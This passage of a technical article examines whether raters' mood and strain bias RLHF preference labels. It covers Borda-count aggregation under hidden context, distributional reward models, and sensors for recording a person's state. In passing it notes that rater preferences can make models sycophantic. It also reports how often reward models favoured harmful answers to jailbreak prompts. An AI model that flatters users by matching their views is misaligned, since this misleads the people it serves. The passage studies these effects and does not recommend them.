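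The expected shift is still three points, whatever the correlation. But a developer trains on one dataset, and with so few independent groups, that dataset could be several points off by chance, even if good and bad months average out in the long run. In this example the chance error is larger than the systematic shift, though a weaker correlation would reduce it. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

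The next step is the reward model. If it fits the 53% exactly, the gap between the two answers' scores grows from zero to

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

Policy optimisation then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the ideal policy would offer comfort about 77% of the time.

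| Share of labels affected, $f$ | Change in preference, $\delta$ | Overall preference | Reward gap | Factor on the odds | Ideal policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 51.0% | 0.04 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 51.2% | 0.05 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 53.0% | 0.12 | 3.3 | 77% |

The first and third rows use illustrative values for $f$ and $\delta$ from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. The middle row is a rough estimate based on psychology research. If strain shifted raters' relative opinion of two answers by 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the mood effect in the replications on life satisfaction, a 50% preference would become about 56%. This may well overestimate the effect, because part of any mood effect should cancel when raters compare two answers. Still, it suggests that an effect psychologists would consider small could noticeably change a model's behaviour.

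The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the same three-point shift would raise the odds by only 13%. It also depends on raters being closely divided. If 90% already preferred the comforting answer, the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would almost always give it, whether or not the raters were strained. Later stages of training may also weaken or reverse the change.

The same calculation applies to any small, consistent bias, including a preference for longer answers. It shows why a rater state shift would be worth worrying about if it existed, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of the effect in RLHF raters. They first posted the paper in July 2026 and revised it in September, and no test of the hypothesis seems to have appeared since.

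### Looking for the effect in finished models

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and stay with it for a long time before suggesting anything. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". Their reasoning comes partly from attachment theory, which holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. It is plausible and fits the finding that people with stronger emotions want more comfort. But those people were talking about their own troubles, while a strained rater is reading about someone else's and might be impatient with a long emotional reply. Since moods can push judgements either way, both the direction and the size of $\delta$ need testing.

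They make five predictions:

| Prediction | What a test needs | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The more distressing material raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Companies' records of individual raters | Raters' tasks may have changed over the same period |
| The pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions | Public models | Developers may want exactly this |
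| Models trained with different raters differ most on emotional prompts | Models with known differences in raters or their conditions | Emotional prompts leave more room for different answers |
| Affected models validate more and redirect less when a user is distressed | The same | Developers may have had different aims |
| When a prompt is borderline, such as one mentioning suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support where others give a stock refusal | The same | Safety policies may differ |

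Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and outsiders cannot test it. The second is the easiest to test but is weak evidence about the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast it with training that makes a model equally warm on every kind of prompt. Hardly any developer would aim for that, since someone asking for a boiling point doesn't need comfort. A company that wanted its chatbot to be kind to distressed users would also produce the predicted pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that the pattern alone can't show that raters' states caused it.

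Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposed audit uses 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model, then repeats the process without a system prompt in case the developer's instructions are hiding what the model learned. Software measures features such as how early validation appears in an answer, how often hedging occurs, and how many sentences validate feelings compared with how many redirect the user to advice or resources. For the trauma and loneliness prompts, the auditor also compares the models' answers with people's replies on peer-support forums. These forums often encourage validation and discourage advice, which could make a model's answers look more ordinary than they are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest adding replies that follow clinical norms to the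 comparison.

The researchers plan to try the measures first on three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after DPO, and one after further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Five answers to each prompt would give 3,000 answers in total. They will check whether the software's labels match independent reference labels, whether the features occur together as predicted, and whether the difference between answers to distressed and neutral prompts changes from one version to the next.

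All three versions were trained from the same base model, so differences between them must come from later training. But OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the newly generated DPO comparisons, so the pilot is poorly suited to detecting the effect of human raters' moods. It could show that preference tuning increased the pattern, perhaps because GPT-4o favoured answers like its own. GPT-4o also wrote some of the answers used for fine-tuning, so the pattern may already be present in the first version. If the pilot finds nothing, the measures may have failed on these models, or preference tuning may not have strengthened the pattern. Neither a positive nor a null result would be much evidence about models trained on labels from people under strain.

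A model may be warm or validating for simpler reasons than rater strain. Its developer may have chosen that style through the training examples, the instructions to raters or the system prompt. Users may perceive warmth that isn't in the text, and a voice interface can make the same words feel more personal. Rested, comfortable raters may like validation too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier research showing that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views, which can produce sycophancy without any change in the raters' state. Several of these causes could operate at once. Researchers would need to compare labels from the same raters in different states, or assign raters to different conditions, to find out how much strain contributes.

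### Working conditions and the quality of labels

One response is to choose raters according to their current state. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, tested a system that chooses who labels each item based on their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. With two settings for fatigue, it produced 37% and 42% more correct labels than a system that used only past accuracy. Models trained on those labels improved in accuracy by only about 2.5% and 3.7%.

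However, the annotators were simulated, and Mortágua assumed the size of the effects. Each one-point change in mood on a ten-point scale altered an annotator's accuracy by 6%. Mortágua based this figure on experiments in which people in a better mood did more arithmetic, then lowered it to be cautious. Mortágua found no measured value for fatigue, so assumed that it began after 50 labels, rose one level every 20 labels, and reduced accuracy by either 2% or 4% per level. The selection system used these same assumed effects, so it is unsurprising that it did better than one that ignored them. The thesis shows what a developer could gain if the effects were this large and someone could measure them. Its tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, also have correct answers, while a preference label usually has none against which to check a tired rater.

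Improving working conditions for all raters doesn't require monitoring their moods. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that psychological support, fair pay and limits on exposure to distressing content may improve the data as well as protect workers. The benefit to the data is unproven, but the case for protecting workers doesn't depend on it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic deadlines and pay that doesn't penalise careful thought, which should also discourage shortcuts.

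Checks on the labels can miss a bias that most raters share. If strain has shifted most raters' judgments in the same direction, they will still agree with one another, and a reward model will still do well at predicting new labels from the same people. Spreading similar prompts across several vendors and several weeks would reduce the chance that one group's bad month dominates the data, but it wouldn't remove a shift common to all the groups. To remove that, a developer would have to change the conditions that cause it, for example by not moving people straight from moderating abuse to ranking replies to users in distress.

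## What a reward model learns when the person's state is not recorded

Even raters who are rested and careful would disagree about how to answer the woman who has fallen behind at work, because the better answer depends on how she feels when she asks. An ordinary reward model can use any feelings she puts into words, even much earlier in the conversation, because a prompt can include the whole history, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). The model needs no separate input for mood as long as raters noticed such cues and chose accordingly.

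A state that nobody recorded is hidden context, which causes more trouble than context the reward model can see. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, also count recorded information as hidden context if the reward model never receives it. One of their examples is a rater whose preferences depend on the day of the week, when the model isn't given the date. A timestamp in the dataset is therefore hidden context until a developer gives it to the model. Text can also give partial evidence of a person's state. Some people who type the same words may be calm and others distressed, but the reward model has to give the same response the same score for all of them.

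### Why training ranks answers by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved how Bradley-Terry training combines these conflicting labels. It ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure that comes from a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. With $n$ possible answers to a prompt, it is

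$$B(y) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of labels that favour $y$ over $y'$ across all the hidden states.

The reason is fairly simple. Training adjusts the scores until no small change to any of them would reduce the loss. For each answer $y$, this means that

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

The left side adds up the model's predicted win rates for $y$, and the right side adds up the actual ones. A fitted model therefore gets every answer's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairings wrong. Raising an answer's score also raises its predicted win rate against any set of opponents, so an answer that wins more often must end up with a higher score. (Counting each answer as tying with itself gives all of them the same opponents.)

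The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, which can make the scores worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. Such a model can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers, because the same weights also have to fit the other comparisons. Skipping the reward model, as DPO does, does not help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

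### The calm user and the distressed user

Suppose the people who send a particular prompt are calm 60% of the time and distressed 40%, and nothing in the text reveals which. The model can offer a plan, comfort, or a mix of both. The table gives each answer's utility, meaning how much good it does the user on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that users label the answers themselves and always choose the one with the higher utility in their current state.

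| Answer | Utility when calm (60%) | Utility when distressed (40%) | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Comfort | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The plan beats both alternatives whenever the user is calm, which is 60% of the time, so its Borda count (its average win rate against the other two answers) is 0.6. The mixed answer beats comfort 60% of the time and the plan 40% of the time, so it scores 0.5. Comfort beats the others only when the user is distressed, so it scores 0.4. Training therefore favours the plan, although its average value is 0.6, and zero for distressed users, while the mixed answer's average value is 0.8. A policy with access to the user's state could give the plan to calm users and comfort to distressed ones, for an average of 1.0. Choosing the plan for everyone loses 0.4 compared with that policy.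 Half of this loss comes from how training combines the labels, and half from not knowing the state when the user asks.

The labels mislead because they record which answer won but not by how much. A calm user prefers the plan to the mixed answer by only 0.2, while a distressed user prefers the mixed answer by 0.8, yet each preference counts as one vote. The mixed answer always ranks second of three, so its Borda count is 0.5 however often users are calm. Training therefore favours whichever of the other two answers suits the more common state, although the mixed answer is the best single choice whenever users are calm between 20% and 80% of the time.

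A Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce these labels exactly. If the plan beats the mixed answer 60% of the time and the mixed answer beats comfort 60% of the time, the formula requires the plan to beat comfort 69% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the closest fit to the observed choice rates, as measured by KL divergence. Here that fit predicts 57% for the first two comparisons and 63% for the third, and the plan's score is only 0.27 higher than the mixed answer's. The ideal policy still gives the plan about 93% of the time if the starting model gives all three answers equally often and $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1.

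Combining the labels differently would not reliably recover the mixed answer. Taking the majority choice for each pair before training would not help, since the plan wins a majority in both of its comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, would also choose the plan. The labels don't contain enough information to identify the best single answer. If the mixed answer were worth 0.2 in both states instead of 0.8, users would make exactly the same choices, but the plan would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons like these can always recover the ranking by average utility.

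The Borda count can rank compromises too high or too low, so Halpern and colleagues' statement that it favours them does not contradict the example. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count.

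### When training gets the average right

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify conditions under which the Borda count and average utility give the same ranking. An answer's utility in a given state can deviate from its average across states. If these deviations are independent across answers and follow the same distribution, training ranks the answers correctly, except under some unusual distributions. Random slips of judgement might meet this condition. The calm and distressed states don't, because distress lowers the plan's utility, raises comfort's and leaves the mixed answer's unchanged.

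Training can still favour the mixed answer if people's choices are noisy. Suppose that within each state people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by a constant $k$. The larger $k$ is, the more consistently they choose the better answer. At $k = 5$, calm users pick the plan over the mixed answer only 73% of the time, while distressed users pick the mixed answer over the plan 98% of the time. The strength of a preference now affects the labels. The Borda counts become 0.63 for the mixed answer, 0.52 for the plan and 0.35 for comfort, so training favours the mixed answer. The plan overtakes it only if calm users choose the plan over the mixed answer more than about 87% of the time.

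Careful, consistent labelling can therefore make this particular problem worse. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad it can get by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a training method delivers. They call this ratio distortion; in the noiseless example it is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. With one comparison per person, they prove that every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

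$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

At $k = 5$, this means that for some mixture of preferences even the best method would deliver only about 40% of the achievable average utility. Nash learning comes close to this limit for large $k$. RLHF does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with $k$ when training must keep the policy near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues were considering differences between people, but the same mathematics applies to one person whose state changes, as long as the state is drawn independently for each label. These are worst cases, and nobody has measured the loss for real changes of mood.

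The result can also depend on which answers raters see. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user each follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the second of three answers has the highest average reward. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% moves DPO's top choice from the second answer to the first. The two types could also be two states of the same person. A developer who generated a few more answers of one kind might then change what the model does for distressed users, even though no one's preferences had changed.

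### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. Instead of giving each answer one score, the reward model predicts a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$, and the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1) - \mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

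where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, the categorical one, divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and predicts the probability of each. This lets it represent an answer that is excellent in one state and useless in another. In both versions, the spread is supposed to remain however much data the developer collects, because it represents variation in the labels and not ignorance about the average.

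To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that the text explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

A low $r^2$ suggests that something outside the text is affecting the labels. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and the other half by how harmless, and they hid which instruction applied. With the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions thus detected the mixture. But 0.53 was the bell-curve version's result for the combined data and the categorical version's result for harmlessness alone, so a developer could not use a fixed threshold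 to detect hidden context.

They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The distributional models did worse when the researchers compared average scores, at 31% and 32%. Comparing the first percentile of each distribution, which penalises an answer that might be very bad, lowered the rates to 20% for the bell-curve version and 13% for the categorical one. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was then about 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from caution about answers with a wide spread, not from predicting the spread alone.

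Applying the same caution to the example would mean choosing the mixed answer, since the plan and comfort are each worthless in one state. That choice is right if the mixed answer is worth 0.8 but wrong if it is worth 0.2. A categorical model could fit the labels perfectly in either case, so the data would not show whether the cautious choice was right. The bell-curve version has a different limitation, which is that it must give the plan the higher mean if it correctly predicts that the plan usually beats the mixed answer.

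### Later distributional models

Real disagreements between raters have proved harder to detect than differences caused by two sets of instructions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models could identify the pairs of answers that divided raters, using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The 2023 bell-curve method scored 0.55 and 0.57, but it correctly predicted which answer people preferred only 53% and 57% of the time, around ten points below the ordinary models.

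Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on how strongly each rater preferred an answer and by allowing the two answers' scores to be correlated. These changes restored the accuracy and raised detection to 0.62 on MultiPref but only 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A categorical model trained on HelpSteer2's individual ratings reached 0.65. These models detect some disagreement, but far too little to reliably identify which prompts depend on a hidden state.

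Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation in the bell-curve model leaves all its predictions unchanged. This doesn't affect $r^2$, but it means that the size of any one answer's spread has no fixed meaning. To fix this, they add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, recording whether it meets a low and a high standard of quality. They prove that these labels determine both the mean and the spread if the bell-curve model is right.

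Labels of this kind would help in the example. If users said whether each answer was worth at least 0.5 to them, the mixed answer would always reach that threshold and the plan would reach it only 60% of the time. However, a good mood could raise the ratings of all the answers, an effect that comparisons cancel out.

Fang and colleagues took the extra labels from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, rather than from users. Among reward models trained on MultiPref, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 72% for Bradley-Terry and 73% for the plain bell-curve model to between 78% and 82% with the extra labels. Some of that gain may come from using a stronger model's judgement. A language model's labels also can't show how much an answer's value to a person changes with their mood.

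*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) goes further, using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to represent distributions with several peaks. Such a distribution would suit the plan in the example, whose utility averages 0.6 but is always either 0 or 1. But two peaks could represent two moods or two groups of people.

### Mood, disagreement and noise look the same

Consider only the choice between the plan and comfort, and suppose again that 60% of the labels favour the plan. Everyone might be calm 60% of the time and choose accordingly. Or 60% of people might always want a plan, while the rest always want comfort. Or everyone might choose at random, with a 60% chance of picking the plan. The labels would look the same in all three cases if each came from a different, anonymous person, and a distributional model would predict the same spread. The cases differ only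 in how often people disagree with themselves:

| Cause of the 60–40 split | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves the same evening | One person disagrees with themselves on days with unrelated moods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing moods | 48% | 0% | 48% |
| Lasting differences between people | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 48% | 48% | 48% |

The right remedy depends on why the labels vary. If moods change, the model should respond to the user's state. If people differ in lasting ways, it should be personalised. If choices are random, neither is needed. Siththaranjan and colleagues count all three as hidden context, so their method would not be expected to separate them. It could also miss a state that nearly all raters share, because labels that all lean the same way need not produce a wide spread.

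Zhang and colleagues read the pairs of answers that divided raters to try to identify why they disagreed. They attributed most disagreements to ambiguous prompts and differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, and relatively few to errors in the answers. This is good evidence that some disagreement has causes other than carelessness. But a person's taste for long answers may depend on how tired they are, and researchers can't tell from the answers whether the same rater would have chosen differently the next day.

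Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot separate lasting disagreement from randomness, or from people having to choose when they have no preference. A better reward model cannot fix this, because the information is missing from the data. Letting raters abstain reveals how often they have no preference. Asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement, which the paper measures by how much more often two different people disagree than one person disagrees with themselves.

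Their model includes only stable types of people and randomness, so it does not include a mood that lasts an evening. The method will count the mood as a lasting difference if the second question comes an hour after the first, and as randomness if it comes on another day. Separating stable type, mood and randomness requires either the combination of same-day and later repeats described earlier or a record of the person's state.

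It would also take far more labels than developers usually collect for one pair of answers. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous labels per comparison, plus up to 64 pairs of repeated labels and 64 labels with the option to abstain. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one. Researchers would probably have to pool many similar prompts, which would work only if a change of mood affected people's choices in much the same way on all of them.

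## How to record a person's state together with a preference label

A record of each person's state makes it far easier to detect whether state affects their choices. Take the earlier example in which strain raises raters' preference for a comforting answer from 50% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

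$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent labels in each group. If the researcher knows which labels came from strained raters, the rates are 0.50 and 0.65, and $n$ is about 170. Without that record, the researcher might compare a batch from a period with no strained raters and a batch in which they gave a fifth of the labels. The rates are then 0.50 and 0.53, and each batch needs about 4,350 labels. The difference is a fifth as large, so it takes about 25 times as many labels to detect.

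Recording state greatly reduces the number of labels needed, even if the researcher can't choose which raters are strained. If a fifth of labels come from strained raters and every label has a record of the rater's state, about 500 labels in total are enough, compared with 8,700 in the two unsorted batches.

These figures assume the record is correct. If the two states are equally common and a sensor identifies each correctly 80% of the time, the observed difference shrinks from 15 points to 9, and the researcher needs about 470 labels per group. At 66% accuracy, the number rises to about 1,660. An imperfect measure can therefore be worth having, but the saving in labels shrinks quickly as its errors increase.

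Labels from one session are usually not independent. If people give ten labels per session and the errors in any two labels from the same session have a correlation of 0.1, the researcher needs about 320 labels per state, instead of the 170 that would be enough if the labels were independent. Having the same people judge in both states would help, because lasting differences between people would no longer add noise to the comparison.

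Knowing someone's state doesn't prove that it caused their choice. When people are upset, they may ask about different problems or do most of their labelling late at night. The researcher should at least have calm and distressed people judge the same pairs of answers.

### Asking people how they feel

Ecological momentary assessment means asking people how they feel at the time, in ordinary life, rather than having them look back over a month. Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEM-STRESS*, a four-week study of two stress-support chatbots. Before and after each chat, participants used a set of pictures to rate how pleasant, activated and in control they felt. The 60 participants completed 772 of 780 possible sessions and gave 1,538 sets of ratings, almost two per session.

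People who received €60 and chatted every other day could evidently bear the burden. Someone comparing 100 pairs of answers in an evening could hardly fill in the scales before each one. A rating at the start and every half hour would be more realistic, though it would miss a change of mood caused by a single upsetting prompt.

Momentary ratings reduce errors of memory, but they still depend on what people notice and are willing to report. A contractor who fears losing work may not admit to being exhausted. The accuracy of a self-report is also hard to judge, because researchers cannot measure a feeling directly.

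Asking about mood can change the judgement too. In the experiments by Schwarz and Clore described earlier, mood stopped affecting people's reported life satisfaction once the researchers drew attention to its cause. A question about mood just before a comparison might have a similar effect. That would help keep a paid rater's mood out of the labels, but it would hide mood's influence from a researcher trying to measure it. If the question comes after the comparison, the answers the person has just read may have changed their mood. A study could randomly assign people to be asked before the comparison, after it or not at all, then check whether the groups' choices differ.

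Researchers could also ask users whether they want comfort, practical help or both. This may be more useful than asking how they feel, because two people who feel equally bad can want different things, and what a person wants is closer to what the reward model has to learn.

### Inferring state without asking

Other methods avoid interrupting people, but each records something different from the feeling itself.

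| Method | What it records | Burden | How measuring may affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Feelings that people put into words | None beyond writing | People may write differently if they know software is looking for emotion |
| Voice | Pitch, pace and volume | None if they already speak to the chatbot | People may speak more carefully when they know about the recording |
| Face | Expressions and head movements | Staying in view of a camera | People may exaggerate or hide their expressions |
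| Ring or watch | Heart rate, sleep and activity | Wearing and charging the device | Seeing the readings may change how stressed people think they are |
| Brain sensors | Electrical activity or blood flow | Fitting the sensors and calibrating them for each person | The equipment may itself be tiring or uncomfortable |

Text is the cheapest source of information about a person's state, but the earlier study of social media posts found that strangers and language models were poor at identifying the writer's emotions. The reward model already reads the prompt, so labelling the prompt's emotion might help the model learn from fewer examples but can't supply context that the prompt leaves out.

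Voice and facial expressions can provide some information that the text lacks. However, according to the recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain the law's purpose, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does so inconsistently. A system that works well on actors or in a laboratory may therefore do badly on a tired user at home.

Wearable devices can miss momentary changes in a person's state. The smart ring in Shimgekar and colleagues' study produced about 160 measurements a day, but most were daily summaries. They could show that a user had slept badly, but not that she became upset at nine in the evening. The researchers also cite evidence that bodily and felt stress correspond only weakly. Their system compared each measurement with the person's own average on earlier days, and it gave priority to the person's own account when it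 conflicted with the measurements. A personal baseline takes days to build, which makes this method hard to use with contractors who may work on a project for one afternoon.

Faster signals are not necessarily clearer measures of a person's state. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a virtual-reality headset to record heart rate and pupil size during each turn of a conversation, then gave the readings to a chatbot. In a preliminary test, 99.6% of judgements recognised emotion-based adaptation when the model had both the readings and an instruction to use them. This shows that the model changed its replies, but not that it identified anyone's emotion correctly. Wei and colleagues treat the readings as ambiguous clues.

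### Faces and brain signals as feedback for robots and games

Most research on faces and brain signals in reinforcement learning measures a person's reaction to what a machine has just done, so the signal serves as a substitute for a preference label. A momentary state exists before the person sees the answer and helps explain the label. A frown could reflect either a reaction or a prior state, so success at reading reactions is only indirect evidence that a sensor could identify states.

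In an early example, *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned six points for picking up a passenger, lost one for hitting a roadblock and lost five for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's points, so the researchers knew which events the viewers should welcome. They then trained a neural network to predict the points from the viewers' faces and head movements.

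The network ranked the three events better than chance on recordings not used in training. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi used their reactions to improve its behaviour, and with nine of them it earned more than a taxi acting at random. The network also helped to rank eight attempts by a robot to sort cans for recycling, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But the reactions were hard to read. When six of the researchers tried to rank the taxi events by watching people's faces, only one did significantly better than chance. The researchers note that a smile can mean satisfaction, amusement or frustration.

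In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study at a science museum in Amsterdam. They analysed data from 498 visitors who pressed keys to praise or criticise a computer-controlled Mario. A network used two seconds of video around each keypress to predict whether the feedback was positive or negative.

| What visitors were doing | Accuracy |
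|---|---|
| Training Mario with keys only | 66% |
| The same, believing that their expressions also counted | 70% |
| Using keys only, while competing with family or friends | 73% |
| Competing, and believing that their expressions also counted | 78% |

Random guessing gave about 50%. The network did better when visitors made stronger expressions, as they did when they thought their faces mattered or when they were competing. Someone reading a chatbot's answer by themselves has neither reason to be expressive, so 66% is probably the more relevant figure, and even that may be too high.

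Mario learned only from the keypresses during the visits. In a later simulation, Li and colleagues replaced the keypresses with the network's guesses and found that Mario could learn from the guesses alone. But the simulation used the moments when people had pressed a key, so the software never had to distinguish reactions to Mario from reactions to a relative in the same room.

Brain signals might seem harder to exaggerate. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, EEG shows a response called an error-related potential. Software used the EEG to estimate the probability $p$ that a person had seen an error. A simulated robot arm learning to move a can around obstacles then received $1-p$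 as part of its reward.

Late in training, the simulated robot arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal, compared with 54% with a detailed reward designed by the researchers and none with a reward based only on success and collisions. The software was 70–90% accurate at detecting error responses for most of the 12 people whose recordings the researchers used. However, the researchers replayed these recordings from an earlier experiment, so nobody was watching the arm during training. The result shows that a noisy signal of this kind can help a robot learn, but not that a live observer could teach it.

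A second study with the same first author, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested how much weight to give the signal. The total reward was

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + w\,(0.5-p)$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for success and avoiding collisions, and $w$ is the weight on the brain signal. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without the signal, 37% with $w=0.3$ and only 14% with $w=0.5$. The researchers think that a large weight amplified the decoder's errors and made the arm too cautious. Results varied so much between runs that the best weight is uncertain, but the general risk is plausible. A developer who gave a noisy reading of a user's mood too much influence could also make a chatbot worse than one that ignored it.

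Slower brain signals, such as blood flow, are also difficult to use. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) used infrared light to track blood flow at the front of the brain while 25 people watched or controlled a robot and two simple games. Its models predicted the player's or machine's performance better than chance, but most performed poorly on new people and new tasks. The blood-flow response also takes about five to seven seconds to appear, by which time a reader may have moved on to another sentence.

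### Sensors and language models

Researchers have started to use sensors with language models, but rarely to measure emotion. The study closest to ordinary preference labelling is *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), in which online workers questioned chatbots about unfamiliar topics and judged the answers. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

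Reward models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, and adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Mouse movements were more useful than gaze overall, partly because people have to scroll through long answers.

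These data show where people directed their attention, not how they felt. A worker may linger over an answer because it is helpful or because it is confusing. Still, the study shows that a website can collect other data alongside preference labels without special equipment, and a short question about mood would be easy to add. However, workers had to calibrate the eye tracker at each session, and the researchers dropped 24 of the 83 workers after checking the quality of their work.

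Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, came closer to measuring a momentary state. They trained software to recognise mental workload from EEG recorded while two people alternated between subtraction and rest. It was 68% accurate for one person and 81% for the other. The same two people then played a spelling game with a voice chatbot. Estimated workload tended to rise over the ten rounds for both, though the trend was statistically significant for only one. The words became harder over the game, which could explain the rise, but growing tiredness could also have contributed.

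The researchers also tried to detect whether two other participants agreed with what the chatbot said. They trained the detection software on brain responses to a cursor that jumped towards or away from a target. Its output kept fluctuating even when there was nothing to agree or disagree with, so they did not test its accuracy in conversation. Brain responses to a cursor jumping the wrong way may not be much like responses to unwelcome advice.

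More accurate results have come from simpler judgements. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) predicted with 81% accuracy whether ten people were satisfied with computer-generated images. They used the prediction to decide whether the system should revise its prompt and try again, without retraining the model. But each participant rated every image twice in quick succession, and the researchers excluded images whose two ratings differed. If momentary states mostly affect close decisions, this would remove many of the cases in which state matters most.

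### Why a calm rater is a poor stand-in for a distressed user

Even a perfect measurement of a calm rater's state may not tell a developer what a distressed user would choose. The economist George Loewenstein calls the underlying problem the hot-cold empathy gap. People who are calm, rested and well fed tend to underestimate how much fear, pain or hunger would change what they want, and people in those "hot" states tend to underestimate how much their wishes will change once the state passes.

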